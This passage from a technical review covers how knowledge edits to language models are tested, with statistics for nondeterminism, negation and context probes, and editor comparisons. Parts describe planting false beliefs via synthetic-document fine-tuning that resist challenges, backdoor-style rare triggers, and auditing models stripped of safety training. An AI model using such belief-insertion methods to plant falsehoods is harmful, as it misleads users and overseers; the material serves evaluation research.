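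Liu and colleagues propose measuring how far the edited model deviates from the original, using KL divergence and top-k overlap at the last token of the query. To test these measures, they used MEMIT, an editor that inserts many facts at once. Its penalty weight λ controls how strongly it protects unrelated knowledge. They made 2,000 edits in a single batch and repeated this at five values of λ, four of which they obtained by raising or lowering the usual value. These are some of the results on zsRE:

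| Model | Exact match | Token match | KL | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.2% | 38.5% | 0 | 100% |
| Strongest protection, λ = 1.5 × 10⁶ | 0.6% | 39.4% | 0.046 | 82.6% |
| Usual setting, λ = 1.5 × 10⁴ | 5.2% | 43.4% | 0.659 | 43.6% |
| Weakest protection, λ = 1.5 × 10² | 4.8% | 42.9% | 1.032 | 29.4% |

At the usual setting, the edited model's most probable next token differed from the unedited model's on more than half of the queries. Yet the edited model scored better than the unedited one on both older measures of preservation, possibly because 2,000 short edits had taught it to answer in the dataset's style.

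Kendall's τ summarizes how well each measure tracked the penalty. It is the share of pairs of settings that two measures order the same way, minus the share they order differently. The reference was how far the edit had moved the model's internal representations of unrelated facts. KL and top-k overlap followed it perfectly, with a τ of 1.00 on both zsRE and a version of CounterFact. On zsRE, exact match scored 0.73 and token match 0.60. On CounterFact, exact match scored 0.20, while comparing the old answer's probability with the new one's scored 0.87.

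These are absolute values, which make the older scores look better than they are on zsRE. Of the 15 pairs of settings on that dataset, exact match wrongly gave the higher score to the model that had moved further in 13, and token match did so in 12. Choosing λ by either score would tend to result in too little protection.

The new measures also ranked ten editing methods more consistently across the two datasets than the older ones did. The rank correlation (τ) was 0.97 for top-1 overlap and 0.28 for exact match. On zsRE, the AlphaEdit method slightly outscored MEMIT on both older measures, but its top-1 overlap was 32.6%, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT.

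The perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from only six models per dataset, including the unedited one, and because a measure of how far outputs moved would be expected to agree with a penalty on how far representations moved. The results for the older scores are stronger evidence, because a useful locality score should not improve as an edit does more damage.

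Using only the last token of the query is a more serious limitation for transformed prompts. The next token after "Michel Rocard is a native speaker of" is the answer, but after the quiz-show prompt it may be "Ladies", from "Ladies and gentlemen". A tester can instead feed both models the original model's full reply and compare their predictions at each position, as Almeida Felicio did. In a long reply, averaging over all positions would dilute a change in the one or two tokens that state the fact, so the tester should report those positions separately.

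### Replies that change without an edit

If a model samples its tokens at random, its replies vary, and some variation remains even with sampling off. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server handles at the same time. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too.

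In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran the same four-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 3,380 questions with sampling off. Restarting the software changed 24.6% of the texts and 1.4% of the grades (right or wrong), so anyone comparing full texts would have concluded that a quarter of the model's behavior had changed. Sending the same questions in a different order changed 29.0% of the texts and 1.7% of the grades. In one case, a setting that speeds up serving and should not affect the output led the model to insert one extra word into a mathematics solution, and its final answer changed from 26 to 13.

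Other studies measured how many grades change when the model stays the same. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions. An identical rerun changed 1.3% of the grades, and rerunning on different software or hardware changed 2.4% to 2.8%. Xu and colleagues compared an untrained model with itself on 200 mathematics problems, and 7.5% of the grades changed. When they repeated the comparison with requests sent one at a time, the figure fell from 8% to 2%, so most of the noise came from processing requests together.

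*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of its hosted models. None of Gemini 3.7 Flash's results changed between runs, while 32 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 294 did, although a change in the length limits affected one model's figures. Results can vary even more on tasks with many steps. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), rerunning a web-browsing agent changed the outcome of 12.1% to 14.3% of tasks.

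Cho and colleagues measured noise in metamorphic tests by taking all 99,099 cases that had violated a relation and running each nine more times with the same inputs. Of these cases, 28% failed in all ten runs, 62% failed in at least six, and 8% never failed again.

They reran only the cases that had failed, so the results do not show how many of the passing cases would have failed on another run. Suppose each of 1,000 test pairs has a 10% chance of failing on any run. About 100 fail the first time, and rerunning those correctly shows that they are erratic but misses the other 900, which are just as erratic. When comparing two model versions, rerunning only the failures is worse than not rerunning at all, because it would remove some of the original model's failures from the count without adding any that the first run missed.

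A violation that keeps recurring is not necessarily a real fault. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of the real faults failed in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms from bad transformations, since a garbled question stays garbled in every run. False alarms from comparing outputs were the least stable, with 0% to 11% failing every time.

### The earlier model as its own baseline

A tester can measure the noise by running the original model f at least twice on every prompt and comparing the runs by the same rule used to compare f with the edited model g. If 4.0% of answers differ between f and g, and 1.7% differ between two runs of f, the edit accounts for roughly 2.3 percentage points.

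The two comparisons must differ only in the edit, so they need the same software, hardware, prompts and number of runs. An activation intervention needs extra code that may itself alter the rounding, so the baseline run of f should use the same code with the intervention strength set to zero.

A single repeat is not enough to set a baseline. In Rane's experiment, pairs of restarts differed on 25 to 62 of the 3,380 questions. An automatic check that used the pair with the fewest differences as its baseline rejected a run in which nothing had changed. Rane recommends at least three runs of the reference model, some with the requests reordered. Xu and colleagues found that four baseline runs were too few for a statistic that counted rare successes, and that the estimate settled only at nine.

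Sometimes the tester can remove the noise altogether. Rane repeated the experiment with code that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever else the server is processing. Every text then stayed exactly the same after restarts and reorderings, though the code ran about 4% slower. Only people who run the model themselves can do this.

If noise remains, the tester can sample many replies per prompt and compare how often each answer occurs. Xu and colleagues sampled 128 replies per problem and counted a change only if the success rate moved clearly across 50%. For the untrained model, this method found one change on the same 200 problems, compared with 15 when using single replies.

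Rerunning the same prompt does not show how much outputs vary with wording. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt without changing the request changed results more than rerunning it did. A tester therefore needs a baseline from the original model on the transformed prompts, and needs several paraphrases of each question to generalize about paraphrases.

### Testing a change in the violation rate

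Suppose a tester tests both models against a paraphrase relation on 1,000 source prompts. The original model violates the relation on 180 prompts and the edited model on 220.

| | g satisfies the relation | g violates it |
|---|---|---|
| f satisfies the relation | 735 | 85 |
| f violates it | 45 | 135 |

McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose status changed. As before, b counts the new violations and r the repairs. If the edit had no effect on the violation rate, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and b and r would be about equal. The statistic is

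(b − r)² / (b + r) = (85 − 45)² / (85 + 45) = 40² / 130 ≈ 12.3.

Under that assumption, values above 3.84 occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 12.3 or more occurs about once in 2,000. The increase is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

The test works on pairs because both models answered the same prompts. Treating the two rates as independent samples would overstate the uncertainty. The formula in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the paired standard error as

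SE = √(b + r − (b − r)²/n) / n,

which is 1.13 percentage points here. The violation rate rose by 4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.2. Ignoring the pairing would widen it to about 0.5 to 7.5.

Suppose that 60 prompts newly violate the relation and 60 newly comply. The statistic is zero and the violation rate is unchanged, but 120 prompts have changed status. Something similar happened when Rane stored some of the model's intermediate values at lower precision. Accuracy barely changed, because 63 answers went from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, but the change rate was about twice that from reordering requests.

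Kübler and colleagues regard such flips as a poor test of damage because flips occur even when nothing meaningful has changed, and no theory predicts how many to expect. One compressed model flipped 8.7% of grades with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and became significantly worse. Their argument is sound for compression, where developers mainly care whether the model got worse. For an edit, wrong answers outside the target that become right are side effects too. Running the original model twice gives an estimate of how many flips to expect. If two runs of f differ in status on 30 of the 1,000 prompts, then 120 changes after the edit need an explanation.

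Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions whose answers never flip under mild random noise. This nearly halved a large benchmark while keeping 86% to 89% of the flips that compression caused. Dropping these questions would be a mistake when testing a model edit, because the lost flips are on prompts where the original model was stable, which makes them the hardest to attribute to noise.

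### Many relations and many follow-ups

A tester who checks 36 relations, each at the 5% level, should expect about two significant results even if the edit did nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 84%.

The strict remedy is to control the chance of any false finding. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) does this by adjusting its 18 tests with Holm's method. With many relations, this may hide real effects. False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. In the usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 · k/m, and reports the first k.

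For example, suppose 20 relations give p-values of 0.0005, 0.004, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.03, with the rest above 0.1. The first five limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125. Only the first four p-values fall below their limits, so those four relations are reported. Holm's method would report only the first.

Xu and colleagues applied false-discovery control to tests of individual problems, then checked the whole procedure by treating one run of the untrained model as the trained one. This produced no findings in any of 11 checks. They also warn that the procedure becomes more lenient when there are many real effects, so the number of findings for two interventions may not be directly comparable.

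Follow-ups from the same source prompt are also not independent tests. If an edit damages the fact behind the Rocard question, the answers to ten paraphrases of it will probably all change. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* acknowledges the same problem in its McNemar tests, which treat five pairs from the same programming task as independent, so it also reports results by task.

Treating follow-ups from the same source prompt as independent can greatly inflate the test statistic. Suppose 80 follow-ups newly violate a relation and 40 newly comply, which gives a statistic of 40²/120 ≈ 13.3. If each source prompt had ten follow-ups that always changed together, only eight source prompts got worse and four got better. The statistic is then 4²/12 ≈ 1.3, which is not significant.

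Real groups usually fall between these extremes. Rane used a cluster bootstrap, which doesn't require assuming how strongly the follow-ups are correlated. The tester draws source prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the follow-ups of each one drawn, recalculates the result, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how much it varies. If the study covers many edits, with several source prompts for each, each edit should be one group.

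### Showing that an edit changed little

A non-significant result does not show that an edit preserved the model's behavior. If three of 20 prompts newly violate the relation and one newly complies, McNemar's statistic is only 1, which is not significant. But the violation rate has risen by 10 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 29. The test was too small to detect even serious damage. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons of original and compressed models routinely have this problem.

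Equivalence testing presumes a meaningful change until the data show otherwise, the reverse of an ordinary significance test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, two one-sided tests. The tester sets the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, in advance. One test must then rule out a rise in the rate as large as the margin or larger, and the other must rule out a fall of that size. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin.

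In the example with 60 changes each way, the 90% interval is about ±1.8 points, so the test would pass with a margin of 2 points but not 1. Passing shows only that the overall rate hardly moved, since 120 prompts still changed status. To show that individual answers stayed the same, the tester must apply the margin to the share that changed, after subtracting the noise baseline. Rane's automatic check does this with a tolerance of half a point and returns pass, fail or inconclusive. With ordinary code, 3,380 questions were too few to clear five of seven settings that turned out to be harmless.

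A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models. None was larger than 4.8 points, and it declared the two versions equivalent within 10 points. That margin would be far too wide for an edit to a single fact. To avoid arguments over which margin to use, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest one that its data support. For the edit with 85 new violations and 45 repairs, that margin would be about 5.9 points.

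Sometimes the tester finds no changes at all. If each prompt had a probability p of changing, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the data do not rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Zero changes in 1,000 prompts are therefore consistent with a change rate of up to 0.3%. Rane's 3,380 identical texts give an upper bound of 0.09%. If the 1,000 prompts were ten close paraphrases each of 100 questions, the bound could be as high as 3%. The bound also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, so a thousand unchanged outputs on paraphrases don't limit the change rate in role-play.

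Small tests of refusals need the same caution. In a test with ten prompts, Xu and colleagues seemed to find that self-training had made a model refuse 10 percentage points less often, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repeats of the larger test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the second was significant. They concluded that any change was smaller than about 11 points, not that there was none.

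### Testing for a shift as the replies come in

The tests so far require the tester to fix the number of prompts beforehand. Checking a p-value after every batch and stopping once it falls below 5% would produce too many false findings. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that allows constant checking.

Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each reply between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The test then works like a series of bets against the claim that the models behave alike. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by

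(1 + φ(s) − φ(s′)) / exp(ε),

where s and s′ are the scores of the old and new models' replies and ε is the amount of change the tester will tolerate. The function φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart. If the models differ by no more than ε, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop and report a shift as soon as it does. With an average gain of 10% per prompt, that would take 32 prompts.

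To try it, they fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and made ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of trials, using up to 2,000 prompts per trial. When they compared a model with itself under different random seeds, false alarms stayed below 5%.

A second experiment checked whether fine-tuning Llama 3 on unrelated tasks changed its toxicity. It used five groups of tasks and set ε to the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings. The test flagged all five fine-tuned models. The most toxic of them was trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less.

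In a translation test, they also set the tolerance, ε, to the distance between Llama 3 with a plain prompt and Llama 3 with worked examples in the prompt. A tester could similarly set ε from the original model's shift between plain and role-play prompts, then check whether the edit shifted the model more than the role-play framing does.

The test has two drawbacks for narrow edits. Richter and colleagues note that it is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only on a rare trigger. The same limitation applies to an edit that damages a few neighboring facts, unless the tester concentrates the prompts on those facts. The test also compares the overall distribution of scores, so opposite changes can cancel. If 60 replies rise from a toxicity score of 0.2 to 0.6 and another 60 fall from 0.6 to 0.2, the distribution stays the same and the test cannot detect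 the changes.

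## Weight edits under transformed prompts

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each solve an equation to change a few matrices in a model. The solution depends much more on the subject's name than on the rest of the sentence, so a tester can predict which transformations are likely to cause problems.

### How locate-then-edit methods work

Researchers call these locate-then-edit methods because they begin by finding where a model recalls facts. When Meng and colleagues ran their noise-and-restore experiment on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, a middle layer, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came from the layer's MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, and little from attention, which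 copies information between tokens.

ROME treats the second matrix of that MLP, W, as a lookup table. The vector that enters W is a key, k, which identifies the subject. The vector that leaves it, Wk, is a value, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. The edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue takes three steps:

1. ROME runs her name through the model after 50 short random texts and averages the keys at the last token of the name. The result is k\*.
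2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model complete the prompt with "English". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a" close to what they were.
3. It replaces W with a matrix that returns exactly v\* for k\* and otherwise disturbs the existing pairs of keys and values as little as possible.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

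where C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Dividing by C steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their editor, MEMIT, no longer requires every new value to be exact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives the reason: thousands of exact requirements would probably conflict or severely damage the model. MEMIT instead minimizes a sum of squared errors,

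Σ‖Ŵkᵢ − vᵢ‖² over the new facts + Σ‖Ŵkⱼ − vⱼ‖² over existing ones.

The second sum is the preservation term, weighted by λ. For a single fact and a single layer, the edit achieves a fraction s/(λ + s) of the intended change, where s depends on how unusual the key is. If s is nine times λ, the edit achieves 90% of the change, and doubling λ reduces that to 82%. MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers (six in GPT-J) and recalculates the remaining change after each one, so later layers can make up some of the shortfall.

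Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the preservation term with a projection. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix K₀ and find the directions that those keys hardly use. They then restrict the change in the weights, Δ, to those directions, so that ΔK₀ = 0 and

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀.

If an edit changed the matrix only along directions that the sampled keys don't use, the matrix would still return exactly the old value for each of those keys. Few directions are completely unused, so AlphaEdit also allows directions whose use falls below a small threshold. The old values are therefore preserved only approximately for sampled keys, and there is no guarantee for keys outside the sample.

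After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 94.2% on paraphrases, compared with 64.7% for MEMIT. But the share of prompts about neighboring subjects on which the model preferred the correct answer to the inserted one fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT.

### Why an edit misses some phrasings and fires on others

Multiplying ROME's new matrix by any key k gives

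Ŵk = Wk + a(k) · (v\* − Wk\*), with a(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The edit always adds the same vector, scaled by a(k). Suppose the keys are two-dimensional, C is the identity matrix and k\* = (1, 0). A paraphrase of the Darrieux prompt with the key (0.9, 0.3) receives 90% of the change. If a long role-play introduction shifts the key to (0.5, 0.8), the prompt receives 50%. A prompt about Michel Rocard with the key (0.1, 1.0) receives 10%, although it should receive none. The later layers are not linear, so half the change could produce the new answer, the old one or something else.

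Words after the subject's name cannot affect the key, because each token receives information only from earlier tokens. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" therefore have identical keys, and the edit adds the same vector to both. Any difference in how the model treats the two prompts must come from its later layers.

Words before the name affect the key. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, encountered this problem when they used AlphaEdit to insert long statements. The activation at the end of the subject also carries information about the sentence so far, so a wordy introduction tied the new value to the introduction as well as to the subject. ROME's random texts are meant to make the key robust to context, but they are only 2 to 10 tokens long, while a role-play framing or a few turns of conversation can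 be hundreds of tokens long.

Without the name, there may be no suitable key. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction. Changing what the model says after "The Space Needle is" does not change what it says after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so a tester who reverses the fact should expect the old answer. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tokens Remember* that edits also often do not hold under alternative encodings of the same text.

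The opposite problem arises when the name appears in a prompt about something other than the edited fact. The edit adds nearly the whole vector to "The profession of Danielle Darrieux was", and the model still gives her profession correctly only if the later layers ignore the part about language. If a user mentions Darrieux and then asks about Rocard, attention can copy the edited information from her name to the end of the prompt.

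A test report should separate these errors into two groups. The edit has failed to carry over if the edited model gets Darrieux's mother tongue wrong when the prompt is reworded, and it has had a side effect if the model changes its answer about Rocard. The main tests divide as follows.

| Transformed prompt | Scope | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt with "not" added | In scope | The new answer appears where it is wrong |
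| A true-or-false question about the new fact | In scope | The edit did not carry over |
| A challenge to the new fact, or a question that depends on it indirectly | In scope | The edit did not carry over |
| The edited statement followed by a question about someone else | Out of scope | Side effect |

### Negation

Liu and colleagues designed the negation test in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* They applied nine locate-then-edit methods to two models, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and counted how often the edited model gave exactly the inserted answer. They also reversed the test, editing with the negated sentence and then asking the plain question. If the model has learned that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, it should not answer "English".

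The table gives the range of scores across the nine methods for Llama 3 8B. Higher scores are better in the second column and worse in the last two.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked with "is" | Edited with "is", asked with "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% | 75.6–86.4% |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% | 81.9–91.9% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% | 67.3–81.8% |
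| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% | 34.2–55.8% |

On the first three datasets, the word "not" made little difference, whether it appeared in the edit or in the question. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits create a shortcut from the subject to the new answer that bypasses the meaning of the sentence. This can happen because the keys are identical.

They also say that every method collapses on every dataset, but their Wiki-Counterfact results contradict this. On that dataset, the edited models rarely gave the inserted answer to a negated question. The key is the same with and without "not" there too, so the later layers can evidently use "not" in some cases. It is unclear why those layers did so only on this dataset.

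More seriously, the main tables have no scores for the unedited models. Before the edit, "English" correctly completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that already gave this completion would fail the test after the edit without having changed its answer. Language models may also handle negation badly in general, in which case part of the failure is an inherited violation.

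To settle this, the tester could also measure how often the original model completes the negated prompt with "English" and how often with "French", its answer to the plain prompt. A high rate of "French" would show that the model was already answering as if "not" were absent before the edit.

### True-or-false questions

Liu and colleagues also tested the same fact with a different form of answer, asking the edited model to judge whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. ROME and its successors search for a value that makes the word "English" more probable, but that search does nothing to make "true" more probable.

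On CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 86.0% of the plain prompts but judged only 31.2% of the statements correctly. With MEMIT, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. On zsRE, accuracy on the true-or-false questions ranged from 45.6% to 55.4% across all nine methods.

The low scores are hard to interpret because each statement combined the original prompt with the inserted answer, so "true" was always correct. A model could score 100% by always outputting "true", or zero by always outputting "false", regardless of what it had learned. The EMMET method's results on MQuAKE suggest that such a bias affected the scores. EMMET inserted only 38.2% of its answers, fewer than most of the other methods, yet it scored 74.1% on the true-or-false questions, while no other method scored above 17%.

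A better version would also include statements that should be false after the edit, including the old fact, and would test the original model on all the statements. If the edit carried over to these prompts, the answer would change from "false" to "true" for the new fact and from "true" to "false" for the old one. A general tendency to answer "false" could not produce both changes.

### The edited statement as context

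Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, looked for side effects by putting the edited statement in front of CounterFact's prompts about neighboring subjects. For example, "The native language of Montesquieu is" became "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the correct answer is still French.

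Some edits have been described as "loud". In one example, ROME was used to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The edit also made words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", more likely.

The table shows how often GPT-J gave the correct answer a higher probability than the inserted one. Each edit was a single fact.

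| Version of GPT-J | Neighboring prompt alone | After the edited statement |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The first column is the usual locality test, which all three edits nearly pass. In the second column, ROME scores 30 points below the unedited model. This is the clearest case in work on weight edits of a side effect that shows up with transformed prompts but not with plain ones.

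The unedited model's score also fell, by 20 points, possibly because models tend to repeat words they have just seen. A tester who measured only the edited model would have attributed its whole 46-point drop to ROME.

The same pattern appeared in the models' full next-token distributions. Adding the statement made the KL divergence between the original and edited models about five times as large for ROME and eleven times as large for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large for constrained fine-tuning.

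Constrained fine-tuning therefore looks like the safest of the three, but it also has the least effect. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, the new fact carried over to only 47.9% of paraphrases, compared with 99.1% for ROME. An edit that takes effect less often has fewer chances to do so in the wrong place, so a tester should always report missed paraphrases and unintended changes together.

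Users could easily produce this kind of prompt by asking about Darrieux and then about Montesquieu in the same conversation, but Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to later research. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that carefully written prompts can also undo an edit's effect, making the model return to its old answers.

### Free replies

Most scores for edits cover only the next few tokens, but users read whole replies, where an edit's effect can fade or spread. Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. After constrained fine-tuning, the model wrote that Curie had worked on vaccines in reply to one prompt, but that he had discovered radium in reply to another. The ROME-edited model described him as a medical researcher in both replies.

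Another check used prompts about Robert Millikan, who was also a physicist. After edits with two older editors, KE and MEND, the model described him as a specialist in medicine, a clear side effect. After the ROME edit, it described him as an astronomer. That was wrong, but it matched the model's output before the edit, so it was the right result for a confined edit.

Fifteen volunteers then compared free text from models edited to contain 50 different facts. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose the text from constrained fine-tuning. However, they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a difference that did not appear in the automatic scores.

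The side effects grow with the number of edits. Fang and colleagues scored fluency by the variety of word sequences in the generated text, which falls when a model repeats itself. Unedited Llama 3 scored 635. After 2,000 edits, it scored 622 with AlphaEdit, 449 with ROME and 437 with MEMIT.

According to Liu and colleagues, Yang and others reported in 2025 that some, but not all, editing methods do much worse when the model writes freely, meaning that the tester neither feeds it the correct answer token by token nor cuts off its reply. Role-play and multi-turn tests require free replies, so if an edit fails one, the tester should check whether it also fails when the model replies freely to the plain question. Otherwise, the tester may blame the role-play for a failure that free writing caused.

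### Challenges and distant inference

Slocum and colleagues asked how deeply a model holds an inserted fact. They used the term "belief depth" for the extent to which the fact influences related answers, survives a challenge and resembles genuine knowledge in the model's activations. They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, in three ways:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) presenting the fact as true, and they used the most effective one.
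- **AlphaEdit.** They broke a detailed account of the fact into single-sentence claims and edited each one.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** They trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test distant inference, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. These requests all depended on the baking temperature but didn't state it. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous replies.

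Prompting and synthetic documents both influenced these answers, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to. AlphaEdit often inserted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest.

One challenge was an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles because the model had just been fine-tuned on something false. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. Models that had learned the fact only from a system prompt often gave it up, and facts inserted with AlphaEdit also failed these challenges. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept to the fact and sometimes argued back, except when it was blatantly false, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

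More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on six false facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The model changed its position in at most about 10% of cases.

An unmodified model that was told to pretend a false fact was true did well on open questions, but badly once it was also told to scrutinize its reasoning. The scrutiny test could therefore distinguish a model that was playing along from one that had absorbed the fact, which the open questions alone could not do.

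AlphaEdit did poorly partly because it replaces one object with another for a given subject, and these facts were whole narratives. Adding more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. The methods also used very different amounts of text, with about 20 million tokens of synthetic documents per fact compared with a list of sentences for AlphaEdit. For a narrow edit such as Darrieux's mother tongue, the comparison mainly shows that success on the edited sentence is weak evidence of success on distant inferences.

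Whether an edit should survive every challenge is also debatable. A paraphrase is a request for the same information, so the answer should not change. But a model that reconsiders its answer when told to distrust recent training is arguably following the instruction. The prompt's meaning doesn't determine which behavior is correct in that case, so the developer has to decide in advance which to require.

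Training on synthetic documents also had a side effect. One of the false facts was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results. After the basic version of the training, the model brought up Relyvrio when a user asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy.

Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced irrelevant mentions of the inserted topics, as did starting each document with a marker that the model was not trained to produce. The final models still mentioned these topics somewhat more often than the original model did. Checking only whether answers are correct could miss this, because an accurate reply can still mention an irrelevant drug. Comparing the reply with the original model's reply shows the irrelevant mention.

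### Collapse after one or a few edits

Detecting the most severe side effect doesn't require a clever prompt. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that a single ROME edit can wreck a model. This happened with 77 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B, a small fraction of the dataset. In the worst GPT-J case, accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 75% to 52%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero.

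In the two GPT models, most of the harmful edits had a single common word as their subject, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". The weights of a collapsed Llama 2 had changed far more than those of a stable edited copy, but the study did not establish why.

Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would be slow, so the study used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity was about 50 for the original GPT-J and 184,391 for the worst edited version. Measuring it on fifty sentences was enough to find the collapsed models. The locality score could not replace perplexity, because one edit to GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score even though perplexity had risen from 68 to 6,275.

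Repeated editing made collapse more common. The study applied 107 edits in a row, using either the harmful edits or ordinary ones. With the harmful edits, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 steps. MEMIT left GPT-2 XL intact, but only 23 of its 107 edits succeeded. With the ordinary edits, ROME and MEMIT avoided collapse, while MEND and constrained fine-tuning again seriously damaged the models.

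Testers should check the edited model's perplexity before running any metamorphic test. A collapsed model may produce the same nonsense for a question and its paraphrase, which satisfies the invariance relation. If it produces different nonsense for each, the tester may waste time looking for a problem with paraphrases.

### Damage that averages hide

An edit can leave the average score nearly unchanged and still harm answers about particular people. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can’t Fix That*, built the Seesaw-CF dataset to measure whether edits make models more biased. Across five models, they found that edited models became less confident about facts concerning Asian and African subjects, though the size of the effect varied. Edits to a person's place of birth, citizenship or gender especially harmed the model's knowledge of unrelated properties, such as field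 of work.

The Darrieux profession prompt tests for this kind of damage. To find a demographic pattern, the tester would need to use many such prompts about people from different regions and report the change between versions separately for each group. Swapping one name for another and requiring the same confidence would work less well, because the original model may already be more accurate about some people than others.

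In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) studied ROME-style edits in models whose knowledge they controlled. Edits tended to spread further when the model linked the subject to many objects or had embedded it firmly. Similarity between relations also affected which other facts were damaged. For Darrieux, this suggests testing relations similar to mother tongue, such as nationality or the language a writer used, before unrelated ones.

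*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the numerical form of an edited prompt instead of using new written prompts. It then compares the original and edited models' final activations on the noisy input. Identical models score 100. After edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 54 and AlphaEdit scored 68.

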